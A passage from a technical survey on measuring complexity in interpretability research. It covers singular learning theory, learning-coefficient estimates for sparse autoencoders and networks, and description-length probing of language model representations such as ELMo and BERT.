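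An SAE becomes a statistical model if we treat its reconstruction error as Gaussian noise, and this model is singular for several reasons. One is that some latents are usually dead, meaning they are never active on any input, so their directions are arbitrary. With 768-dimensional activations, each latent has 768 encoder weights, a bias and 768 decoder weights. If a tenth of 16,384 latents are dead, about 2.5 million parameters have no effect, yet they add about 35 million points to BIC at a million activations.

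Duplicated directions have a similar effect. If two latents have the same direction and always fire together, the SAE can shift activity between them without changing the reconstruction or the L1 penalty, which grows with total activity. Two latents can also cancel if they fire together with equal strength in opposite directions. The L1 penalty discourages such pairs in an SAE, but nothing prevents them in a multilayer probe trained without a penalty.

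Swapping two hidden units also leaves every prediction unchanged, but this alone does little to make parameter counts misleading. Ten hidden units have 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, and if nothing else is redundant, each ordering gives an isolated optimum with the usual bell-shaped peak. Summing the peaks raises the log marginal likelihood by 15.1 regardless of the number of examples, and BIC ignores such constants. Parameter counts start to misstate complexity when the optima join into lines or surfaces.

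### Measuring complexity by volume

BIC assumes that the likelihood has a peak that narrows in every direction as $n$ grows. If the best parameter values form a line, the likelihood has a ridge along that line, and more data does not shorten it. That direction should add nothing to the complexity penalty, but BIC counts it as a full parameter.

Volume gives a more general measure. With $n$ examples, the data cannot reliably distinguish the best parameter value from one whose expected loss per example is higher by less than about $1/n$. The marginal likelihood is therefore roughly the likelihood at the optimum multiplied by the share of parameter space, weighted by the prior, that lies within this tolerance. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the share is approximately

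$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient (unrelated to the penalty strength $\lambda$ of earlier sections) and $m$ is a whole number called its multiplicity. In a regular model the region is an ellipsoid, so $\lambda=k/2$ and $m=1$. Setting $\varepsilon=1/n$ and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's expansion of the free energy, which is the negative log of the marginal likelihood:

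$$F=nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+R_n$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on the data, $w_0$ is a parameter value that predicts best in the whole population, and $R_n$ is a random remainder that does not grow with $n$. The units are nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The scale is half that of BIC as defined earlier, so BIC's penalty here is $\tfrac12\ln n$ per parameter.

The simplest singular example is $y=abx+\text{noise}$, where $x$ and the noise both have variance 1 and the true product $ab$ is zero. The expected excess loss is $a^2b^2/2$, so the optimal points form a cross where $a=0$ or $b=0$. Suppose there are 1,500 examples and the prior is uniform over the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1. The excess loss is below 1/1,500 wherever $|ab|<0.0365$, which is 15.7% of the square. If $a$ and $b$ were instead the slopes of two unrelated inputs, the excess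 loss would be $(a^2+b^2)/2$, and the corresponding region would be a small disc covering 0.1% of the square.

Watanabe's general method is to change coordinates until the excess loss near the optimum is a product of even powers, $u_1^{2p_1}u_2^{2p_2}\cdots$. This change scales volume in proportion to $|u_1|^{q_1}|u_2|^{q_2}\cdots$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $(q_j+1)/2p_j$, and $m$ is the number of coordinates with that value. The expression $a^2b^2$ already has the right form, with $p_1=p_2=1$ and $q_1=q_2=0$. Both coordinates give 1/2, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. At $n=1{,}500$ the penalty is 3.66 − 1.99 ≈ 1.7 nats, compared with 7.3 under BIC.

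| Model | Parameters | λ | m | Charge at n = 1,500 (nats) | BIC's charge (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slope, y = cx | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Slopes of two unrelated inputs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| y = abx, true product not zero | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| y = abx, true product zero | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| Small neural network in Watanabe's paper | 3 | 3/4 | 1 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
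| Linear network with 3 inputs, 3 hidden units, 4 outputs | 21 | 6 | 1 | 43.9 | 76.8 |

The linear network that Liu and Suzuki use as a test case has redundant weights. Its 21 weights multiply out to a 4-by-3 matrix with only 12 entries, and $\lambda$ is 6, half the number of entries.

The table also shows that $\lambda$ depends on more than the set of functions a model can represent. The models $y=cx$ and $y=abx$ can represent the same lines, but if the true slope is zero, $y=abx$ has the lower complexity penalty because a uniform prior on $a$ and $b$ puts more weight on products close to zero. The penalty for $y=abx$ also depends on whether the true product is zero, which the researcher is trying to find out.

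BIC's penalty is too large, but this does not make it a cautious test, because its fit term errs in the opposite direction. Watanabe notes that fitting noise improves the training fit much more in a singular model than in a regular one. For the probe with one hidden unit, training can search all possible input weights for a unit that happens to match the labels, much like searching a dictionary for the latent with the highest correlation.

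### Two replacements for BIC

Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the free energy without a formula for $\lambda$. It uses a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power $\beta$, called the inverse temperature, before it multiplies the prior. A smaller $\beta$ lets the parameters wander further from the optimum, and on average their total loss then exceeds the optimum's by about $\lambda/\beta$. With $\beta=1/\ln n$ the excess is $\lambda\ln n$, which is the charge we want, so the criterion is simply the average total loss at that temperature:

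$$\text{WBIC}=\mathbb{E}_w^{\beta}\left[nL_n(w)\right],\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\ln n}$$

At 1,500 examples, $\beta$ is 0.137, so each example has about a seventh of its usual weight. WBIC needs a sampler that covers the whole posterior, which is practical only for small models. It matches the free energy up to a random error of order $\sqrt{\ln n}$, or up to a constant if the model is regular. It also omits the multiplicity term, so its complexity penalty for the product example is about 3.7 nats instead of 1.7.

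WBIC is also known to overestimate the marginal likelihood. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, traces this bias to a positive constant called the singular fluctuation. In a regression on 42 measurements of pine wood, the exact log marginal likelihoods of two competing models were −310.1 and −301.7, while WBIC gave −308.1 and −299.3. Subtracting an estimate of the fluctuation brought both figures closer to the exact values. But model selection depends on the difference between the models, and the correction made that less accurate. The exact difference was 8.4, while plain WBIC gave 8.8 and the corrected version gave 9.3, because the biases in the two plain WBIC values had nearly cancelled.

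Liu and Suzuki object that the model WBIC selects can depend on the temperature. With data from a mixture of two Gaussians, it selected the correct two components at $\beta=1/\ln n$ but selected three at $\beta=10/\ln n$. The second setting weakens this objection, because it reduces the complexity penalty to a tenth of its value at the first and no longer approximates the free energy. A more worrying result is that WBIC favored two components over three by only 0.24 nats at the correct temperature, $\beta=1/\ln n$.

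Drton and Plummer's singular BIC (sBIC) avoids sampling by using known values of $\lambda$ and $m$. These values depend on which model is true, so sBIC averages over the possibilities, as Imai (2019) explains in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*. For each smaller model contained in the candidate, it approximates the candidate's marginal likelihood as if that smaller model were true, then weights the result by how well the data support that smaller model. In the product example, the penalty is between 1.7 nats (if the data favour "no relation") and 3.7 nats (if they favour a non-zero slope).

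The error of sBIC stays bounded as $n$ grows, which is an advantage over WBIC, but sBIC requires much more prior knowledge about the model. Exact learning coefficients are known for few models. If only an upper bound is available, sBIC uses the bound and sets $m=1$, which makes the complexity penalty too large. Liu and Suzuki add that the maximum-likelihood estimate must exist and the parameter space must be bounded.

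A researcher can also estimate $\lambda$ by sampling and use the estimate in sBIC. Imai tested several estimators on a Gaussian mixture whose true $\lambda$ is 0.75. The best estimator that needs only one sampling run averaged 0.835 with 50 examples and 0.764 with 1,000, but its standard deviation was about 0.14 at both sizes. A low-compute approximation to an older method averaged between 0.82 and 1.43 with 1,000 examples, depending on a tuning constant.

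The underlying theory also makes assumptions that fail for SAEs and most probes. It treats the examples as independent and requires the log-likelihood to be a smooth (analytic) function of the parameters, which ReLU units violate. If no parameter value reproduces the true distribution and the model is singular, one of Watanabe's conditions generally fails too. Held-out loss is therefore still the better choice for a multilayer probe.

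### Sampling around trained weights

Nobody can sample the whole posterior of a language model, so researchers estimate a local learning coefficient, which applies the volume law only to the neighbourhood of the trained weights $w^*$. The standard estimator, in the form that Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) give in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[L_n(w)\right]-L_n(w^*)\right)$$

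where the average is over weights drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

The second term in the exponent keeps the samples close to $w^*$. A program draws them by starting at $w^*$ and repeatedly taking a gradient step on a small batch of text, adding random noise each time. If the loss rises quickly as the weights drift, the estimate is high.

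Near an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, one can work out what a perfect sampler would return. If $h_j$ is the curvature of the average loss along its $j$-th principal direction, the result is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_j\frac{n\beta h_j}{n\beta h_j+\gamma}$$

This is half the effective degrees of freedom of a ridge probe with ridge penalty $\gamma$, so the estimate depends on the settings as well as on the network. Urdshals and colleagues used $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$. At these settings, a direction with curvature 10 counts for half its full value, and one with much lower curvature counts for very little, even if it is not flat. They acknowledge that the only temperature with a theoretical justification, $\beta=1/\ln n$, did not give stable estimates in their setting, and that the usual convergence theorems for the sampler do not cover all neural networks.

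Exact learning coefficients are now available for some very small networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm for models with two parameters and compares its output with sampled estimates. The test networks raise each hidden unit to a fixed power and reuse the same weights at every layer. The sampled estimates were too low in every case that ran successfully. For networks that square their units, the shortfall grew from 9.7% with one layer to 75.2% with five. The sampler used the same settings throughout, and better tuning might have reduced the errors.

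The estimates fell with depth, as the exact values do, so they mostly support the usual defense of the method, that it at least ranks models correctly. But they reversed the order of a pair of two-layer networks. The exact coefficient is 0.1875 for cubed units and 0.15 for units raised to the fourth power, while the estimates were 0.081 and 0.093.

### Code lengths and compressed networks

Urdshals and colleagues connect the learning coefficient to description length, the number of bits needed to transmit data using a model. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a probability distribution chosen from the model, then the data encoded with that distribution. Specifying the distribution more precisely takes more bits but reduces the number needed to encode the data.

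Their code places a grid of distributions over the model, spaced so that neighbours differ by about $1/n$ in expected loss. It gives a short codeword to a distribution that many parameter values can produce and a long one to a distribution that requires precise values. The length of the codeword is therefore the negative logarithm of a share of parameter volume, and the volume law applies again. The paper proves that, compared with a sender who knows the true distribution, the total excess length is

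$$\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$$

plus a remainder that stays bounded. In the product example, the two leading terms come to 2.4 bits, against 10.6 for a code that treats the parameters as two separate slopes. The proof assumes independent data, a finite set of possible observations, and a true distribution that the model can represent exactly.

The paper also argues, less formally, that a network with a lower coefficient should tolerate coarser rounding of its weights. If the loss may rise by at most $\varepsilon$, each weight needs about $(\lambda/d)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, where $d$ is the number of weights. The researchers used Pythia, a family of language models with published training checkpoints, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the loss increase below 0.5 and compared it with the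 estimated coefficient.

Within each model, a straight line fitted the relationship with an $R^2$ of about 0.98 or higher, but the fits left out some checkpoints. The paper calls the relationship linear in bits in one place and linear in the number of levels in another. Only the first matches the formula, since the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of levels, although the two are hard to tell apart over a short range. Replacing weight matrices with smaller factors gave a similar but looser trend, which flattened late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare.

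Training time is a serious confounder in these results. The estimated coefficient rises steadily during training in all but the smallest models, and so does the number of levels needed. Any other quantity that rises during training would also correlate with compressibility. A more demanding test would compare networks with different coefficients at the same stage of training.

### Coefficients for single directions

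None of these results concerns an individual feature. In an exploratory experiment on GPT-2 small, two researchers tried to address this by estimating a coefficient for one direction at a time. They compared the directions of the first 500 latents of an SAE trained on the ninth layer with 500 random directions of the same length, using 213 text sequences of 32 tokens each.

Their main version, the functional estimate, measures the complexity of the computation that produces a direction's value. The researchers projected the layer's activations onto the direction and set values below one standard deviation to zero. They then applied the sampling estimator, using the squared change in these values as the loss. A high coefficient means many of the network's earlier weights must stay close to their trained values to preserve the direction's activity. The estimates averaged 60.7 for SAE directions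 (standard deviation 15.2) and 21.9 for random ones (standard deviation 2.5).

In a second version, the behavioural estimate, they computed the direction's value with perturbed weights, inserted that value into the original network and measured how much the output changed. This separated the groups less well, with averages of 52.7 and 47.8. They also tried simpler measures based on ablation, which overwrites a direction's value with a constant. For each measure, they found the single cut-off that best separated the two groups.

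| Measure | Directions on the wrong side of the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Functional estimate | 0.4% |
| Change in output after replacing the value with its mean | 1.0% |
| How concentrated the change in output is after setting the value to zero | 4.6% |
| Behavioural estimate | 8.5% |

The first two rows show 4 and 10 errors among 1,000 directions, and the researchers regard the two measures as comparable. They chose the sampler's settings by hand, looking for runs with well-behaved curves, and reported the ablation variants that separated the groups best. They were not sure beforehand that SAE directions would have higher coefficients. They caution that the experiment covers one layer near the end of one model, and they had not yet checked the method on small networks with known answers.

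Random directions are a weak comparison because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Directions with more variance produce larger squared changes, which may raise their estimates even if the computation behind them is no more complex. The formula for a bowl-shaped minimum shows that multiplying a loss by a constant changes the estimate at fixed settings, even though the true learning coefficient stays the same. A better comparison would use random directions with the same variance as the SAE directions, or mixtures of several latents.

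Even if the experiment had separated SAE directions from random ones perfectly, it would not show whether a particular latent is real. Nobody knew which of the 500 latents were spurious, so the 0.4% is not an error rate for detecting false features. If a new latent had a coefficient of 60, that would not show that its particular direction is meaningful, because an arbitrary mixture of several latents could score just as high. Disturbing any of the computations behind the mixture would change its value. A low coefficient would not be evidence against a latent either, since a latent that tracks the identity of the current word needs little computation and may still be important to the network.

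## Description length of labels as a test of a probe

A code length can penalize a probe's complexity without a parameter count or a learning coefficient. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has both the activations and their labels, and who wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. If both had the same trained probe, a label that the probe assigned probability $p$ would take $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label with probability 0.9 would take 0.15 bits and one with probability 0.1 would take 3.3. But the receiver has no probe yet, so the message has to convey one, directly or indirectly. The whole message is short if the relationship between activations and labels is simple. If there is no relationship, no scheme reliably beats sending the plain list of labels.

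### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, conveys the probe without ever sending its weights:

1. Sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, training algorithm and random seed, and divide the $n$ examples into blocks that end at $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$.
2. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels with a uniform code, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes.
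3. Both sides train the probe on those labels. They follow the same recipe, so they get the same weights.
4. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block, at a cost equal to the probe's total cross-entropy on it in bits.
5. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until the last block.

The total is

$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

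where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. Nobody actually transmits anything. The researcher trains an ordinary probe on growing subsets and adds up its losses on the blocks that follow. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the subset each time.

Suppose there are 800 yes-or-no labels and the blocks end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on two representations, A and B.

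| Labels | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 80 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.60 | 120 | 0.90 | 180 |
| 401–800 | 0.45 | 180 | 0.50 | 200 |
| All | | 480 | | 580 |

After training on all 800 labels, the two probes might both be about 90% accurate with a loss of 0.4 bits per label, so accuracy would not distinguish them. Their code lengths differ because the probe on B needed several hundred examples to learn what the probe on A learned from the first hundred. At 0.4 bits per label, the labels would take 320 bits to send if the receiver already had the final probe. Voita and Titov interpret the rest of each code, 160 bits for A and 260 for B, as the bits needed to describe the model.

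For a long time, that interpretation was a heuristic. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the remainder can serve as an upper bound on a description length of the trained parameters. This length is relative to the distribution of trained parameters that the learning algorithm induces on the given inputs, so 160 bits is not the length of the weights written out in full.

The online code also limits how often noise can produce a large saving. It assigns a probability to each of the $2^{800}$ possible label sequences, and these probabilities sum to one, so at most $2^{800-k}$ sequences can have a code at least $k$ bits shorter than the plain list. If the labels are coin tosses, the chance of saving $k$ bits or more is at most $2^{-k}$, which is below one in a million for 20 bits. This bound holds at any sample size and for any probe, including the singular ones for which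 BIC's parameter count is wrong. A researcher who tries 16,384 latents and reports the shortest code has to subtract $\log_2 16{,}384=14$ bits from the saving. This is the same as the extended BIC's search penalty of 19.4, converted to bits.

The guarantee assumes balanced labels. If a property occurs in a tenth of the examples, a probe that ignores the activations and learns only this base rate needs 0.47 bits per label, less than half the 1 bit that a uniform code uses. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), which probes models of word formation for features of speech sounds, reports a compression score, the uniform code length divided by the online code length. With unbalanced labels, this score can exceed 2 even when the probe ignores the activations, so the better baseline is a code that learns only the class frequencies.

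### The variational code

The sender could also transmit the weights outright. At 16 bits each, the 769 parameters of a linear probe on BERT would cost 12,304 bits, far more than the 800 labels they are supposed to compress. The variational code reduces this by specifying each weight only as precisely as the labels require:

$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2p_\theta(y_i\mid h_i)\right]$$

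Here $\alpha$ is a prior distribution over the weights that both sides agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is a distribution that expresses what the labels reveal about them. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$, and the second is the expected cost of the labels. Training chooses the $\beta$ with the smallest total. (BIC, halved and converted to bits, approximates this kind of code length for regular models.)

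With a standard normal prior, a weight estimated from the data as 1 ± 0.1 adds 3.3 bits to the description length. A weight that the data do not constrain keeps its prior distribution and adds nothing. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours sparse networks, so training also removes unnecessary units from the probe, and the researcher can inspect those that remain. The online code requires only ordinary probe training and is easier to implement.

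### Results on real, random and untrained material

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, a 2018 language model. Its embedding layer (layer 0) represents each word without its context, and the two layers above it are contextual. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and predicted the part of speech of about 950,000 words of English text. They compared this with a control task that gives every word type a fixed random tag. Code lengths below are in thousands of bits (kilobits).

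| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Online code, real / control | Variational code, real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags had a much longer description length. The variational probe at layer 0 also kept more units after pruning for the random tags, with 214 and 137 in its two hidden layers, compared with 33 and 49 for the real tags.

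The control labels still compressed well. At layer 0, their online code was about 17 times shorter than the uniform code, because a word's random tag is predictable once the word has appeared. A short code by itself therefore shows only that the labels have some regularity, and the comparison with the control is needed to connect that regularity to grammar.

The ranking by code length was stable across ten versions of the probe, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten versions, but the code was always shorter for the real tags. The size of the gap was less stable, since the online code stayed between 163 and 173 kilobits for the real tags but ranged from 275 to 438 for the random ones. Across five random seeds, accuracy was sometimes higher at layer 1 and sometimes at layer 2, while the code lengths for the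 two layers stayed well separated.

The two codes might not have agreed, since Blier and Ollivier had found in 2018 that variational codes compressed image labels much less than online codes did. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method used in that work caused the difference.

In a second set of experiments, they kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices. These are the results for the first contextual layer, again in kilobits:

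| Task | Accuracy, trained / random | Online code, trained | Online code, random | Online code, embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Phrase types | 86.4% / 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 94.0% / 90.3% | 74 | 106 | 175 |
| Named entities | 95.0% / 93.5% | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9% / 84.4% | 212 | 365 | 381 |
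| Coreference | 92.9% / 90.7% | 51 | 65 | 60 |
| Relations between nouns | 75.2% / 69.1% | 8.8 | 11.8 | 15.9 |

Training shortened the code in 27 of the 28 comparisons (seven tasks, two layers and two codes). The exception was coreference at layer 2, where the variational code was 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one. How much the trained network improves on an untrained one varies a lot by task. Relative to the embeddings, random layers shortened the code by 68% as much as the trained layer did for grammatical dependencies, but only 9% as much for semantic roles. Much of what a dependency probe reads from ELMo's first contextual layer is therefore available from any mixture of neighbouring words.

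### The data-processing objection

Many researchers describe probing as measuring how much information activations contain about a label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take this description literally and show that it leads to a dead end. The information that a representation $R$ carries about a label $T$ is the mutual information

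$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy on new data can never be lower than $H(T\mid R)$. Subtracting it from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, the researcher should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, and there is no difference between a probe that "learned the task" and a representation that encodes it.

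The trouble comes from the data-processing inequality, which states that computing a function of some data cannot increase its information about anything else. The activations $R$ are a function of the sentence $S$, so $I(T;R)\le I(T;S)$. There are only countably many sentences, and activations lie in a continuous space, so it is reasonable to assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. A function could then recover each sentence from its activations. Applying the inequality to that function gives $I(T;S)\le I(T;R)$, so the two quantities are equal. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language, and its result would be the same for every layer of every network that keeps sentences distinct, trained or not.

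Real probes fell far short of this ideal in the paper's experiments. For each of eleven languages, the researchers trained 50 deep probes on BERT and 50 on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and used the best probe for each. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a difference of 4.4% of the original uncertainty. For labels of grammatical dependencies, the largest difference in any language was 12%. BERT's estimated mutual information with parts of speech was higher than fastText's in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. The true value for BERT cannot be lower than the value for fastText, because BERT's vectors determine the word and hence its fastText vector. The Turkish result reflects the difficulty of learning to predict parts of speech from BERT's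 vectors with about 38,000 training words.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and call for a rigorous definition of that ease. Description length is one candidate. Using a representation to encode labels can reduce the average code length below the label entropy by at most the mutual information, but the code length also depends on how hard it is to find the relationship between the representation and the labels. Two representations with the same mutual information can therefore give very different code lengths.

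### Information that a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information instead. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any member of the family achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2f[X](Y)\right],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

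The symbol $\varnothing$ means the predictor gets no input, and the family must include predictors that ignore their input. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, the definition reduces to mutual information. For smaller families, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries as much Shannon information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it.

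The same happens with the label from the first section that is "yes" exactly when two properties differ. If a layer stores the properties on separate axes, it has one bit of mutual information with the label, but a linear probe can use none of it. If the next layer computes whether the properties differ and stores the result on its own axis, the linearly usable information rises from zero to one bit. Mutual information stays at one bit, so it doesn't reflect this computation.

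Usable information also has an estimation guarantee. Suppose every log-probability lies between $-B$ and $B$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the estimate from $n$ examples is then within

$$4\,\mathfrak R_n+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the true value, where $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how well the family can fit random noise on $n$ examples. The bound is loose for probing-sized datasets. With 800 labels, $B=5$ nats and $\delta=0.05$, the second term alone is 0.87 nats, more than the 0.69 nats of information in a yes-or-no label.

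Usable information depends on the best predictor in the family, not on how many examples it takes to find it. If the probes on A and B in the example both settle at a loss of 0.4 bits per label, A and B both have 0.6 bits of usable information, even though their online code lengths differ by 100 bits. Usable information is therefore the better measure of whether a later layer could read a property linearly, but the online code is better when the question is how little data reveals the property.

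*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) builds on the same definition. It also uses a conditional version, which measures the information about a label that a predictor can use beyond what another variable already provides. If that variable is the word embedding, the conditional version measures what the contextual layers add. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is meant to isolate the same gain.

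### Accuracy and complexity as separate axes

Code length and usable information both depend on a choice about how much complexity to allow, but neither shows that choice. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) proposes making it visible by training many probes on each representation and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises it in one number, though the paper advises against reporting that number without the curve.

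They measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For multilayer probes, they measured how accurately the probe could memorise shuffled labels on the training set.

In the part-of-speech curves, with complexity measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and plain word-identity vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This is probably because the task is too easy. Looking up each word's tag in a dictionary built from the training set is 86% accurate in English, so a simple probe does best with vectors that encode the word's identity directly.

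The researchers then turned to full dependency parsing, which requires the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. In English the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 to fastText's 0.27. A trained network's poor score may therefore reflect the label more than the network, and the same applies to description length.

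### Description length as Bayesian evidence

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, which selects probes by their marginal likelihood, or evidence, gives another answer to the data-processing objection. The paper treats a representation and a probe as one model and asks how strongly that model favoured the observed labels before seeing them. Its measure is closely related to the online code. By the chain rule of probability,

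$$p(y_{1:n}\mid h_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1},h_{1:n})$$

so the evidence is a product of predictions, each based on the labels so far. Its negative logarithm is the length of an online code with one label per block, in which each prediction averages over all weights according to how well they fit the earlier labels. If A and B had scored 480 and 580 bits under such a code, the evidence would favour A by a factor of $2^{100}$.

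Across 28 tasks, random vectors never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. The random vectors were drawn afresh for every token and carried no information, so they are a much weaker baseline than an untrained network. Among the pretrained representations, BERT was better for grammatical case in every language except Turkish, and fastText was better for tense. On BoolQ (question answering) and RTE (inference), no representation scored much above the random vectors.

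The best probe for word-level tasks usually had a hidden layer, and linear probes overfitted when the penalty on their weights was too weak. Always using a linear probe can therefore lead to either underfitting or overfitting. Unlike this paper, Voita and Titov use the same probe for every layer they compare, which could favour a layer that happens to suit that probe. They tried ten versions of the probe on ELMo, which reduces this concern for that model.

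### What a code length depends on

The choice of blocks can affect the description length as much as the choice of representation. If the blocks in the example ended only at 400 and 800, representation A would need 400 + 180 = 580 bits, the same as B needed before, and B would need 600. The gap would shrink from 100 bits to 20, because the uniform code would cover the part of the data where A does better. The order of the examples also matters, since an unrepresentative first block leads to a poor first probe. Unlike exact Bayesian evidence, the description length from a probe retrained at only a few block ends depends on this order. A researcher can repeat the calculation with several random orders, keeping the block ends fixed, and report the spread.

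The code length also depends on how the probe learns. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the online code has no explicit penalty for complexity and depends on the learning algorithm instead. This is convenient for neural networks, but it leaves the choice of how to penalize complexity implicit. In the example, the probe trains on 100, 200 and 400 labels before encoding the next block. With 768-dimensional activations, the probe can separate training sets this small whatever their labels. Without a weight penalty, it therefore becomes extremely confident, and each mistake on the next block adds many bits to the code length. The strength of the penalty largely determines the early losses, so two studies that use different penalties can report different code lengths for the same activations.

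In the variational code, the corresponding choice is the prior. A weight of 1 ± 0.1 takes 3.3 bits to encode under a normal prior with standard deviation 1, and 5.9 bits if the standard deviation is 10. If all 769 parameters needed that precision, the wider prior would add 2,000 bits, more than twice the number needed to send 800 labels uncoded. *Pareto Probing* makes the general objection that one can always choose a prior that favours a particular kind of probe.

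Dependence between tokens is the most serious problem for this test. If each of the 500 film reviews from the discussion of BIC is labeled by a coin toss, and all 200 of its tokens get that label, the labels contain 500 bits of randomness. A uniform code for the 100,000 token labels, however, uses 100,000 bits. If the researcher shuffles the tokens, nearly every review has appeared by the time 3.2% of the data has been encoded. The code can then become very short even though the labels are noise, for the same reason that a random split of tokens spoils held-out testing. Keeping each review within one block prevents this leak. But a lucky guess about a review would still count 200 times, once per token, so the guarantee of $2^{-k}$ holds only with one label per review, for example on averaged activations.

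Recent studies have taken the method beyond parts of speech. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the online code to measure how pretrained language models encode gender. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies it to Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. The researchers update the probe batch by batch, mixing in older examples, instead of retraining it at each step. On a control task, they expect a good probe to need at least about as many bits as the uniform code. Voita and Titov's probes would fail that standard. Their control task gives a word the same label every time it appears, and all ten versions of the probe compressed those labels at least fivefold. The right expectation therefore depends on how the researcher builds the control.

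Barez and colleagues recommend using description length to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, along with simple probes and a random-representation baseline. They also treat probing as a way to generate hypotheses about a network, which they would then test by intervening on it. A short code shows that a property is easy to extract from the activations, but it doesn't show whether any later layer uses that property. For example, ELMo's first contextual layer has the shortest code for parts of speech, but Voita and Titov didn't alter that layer to see whether the model's predictions changed.

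## Description length of activations as a test of a dictionary

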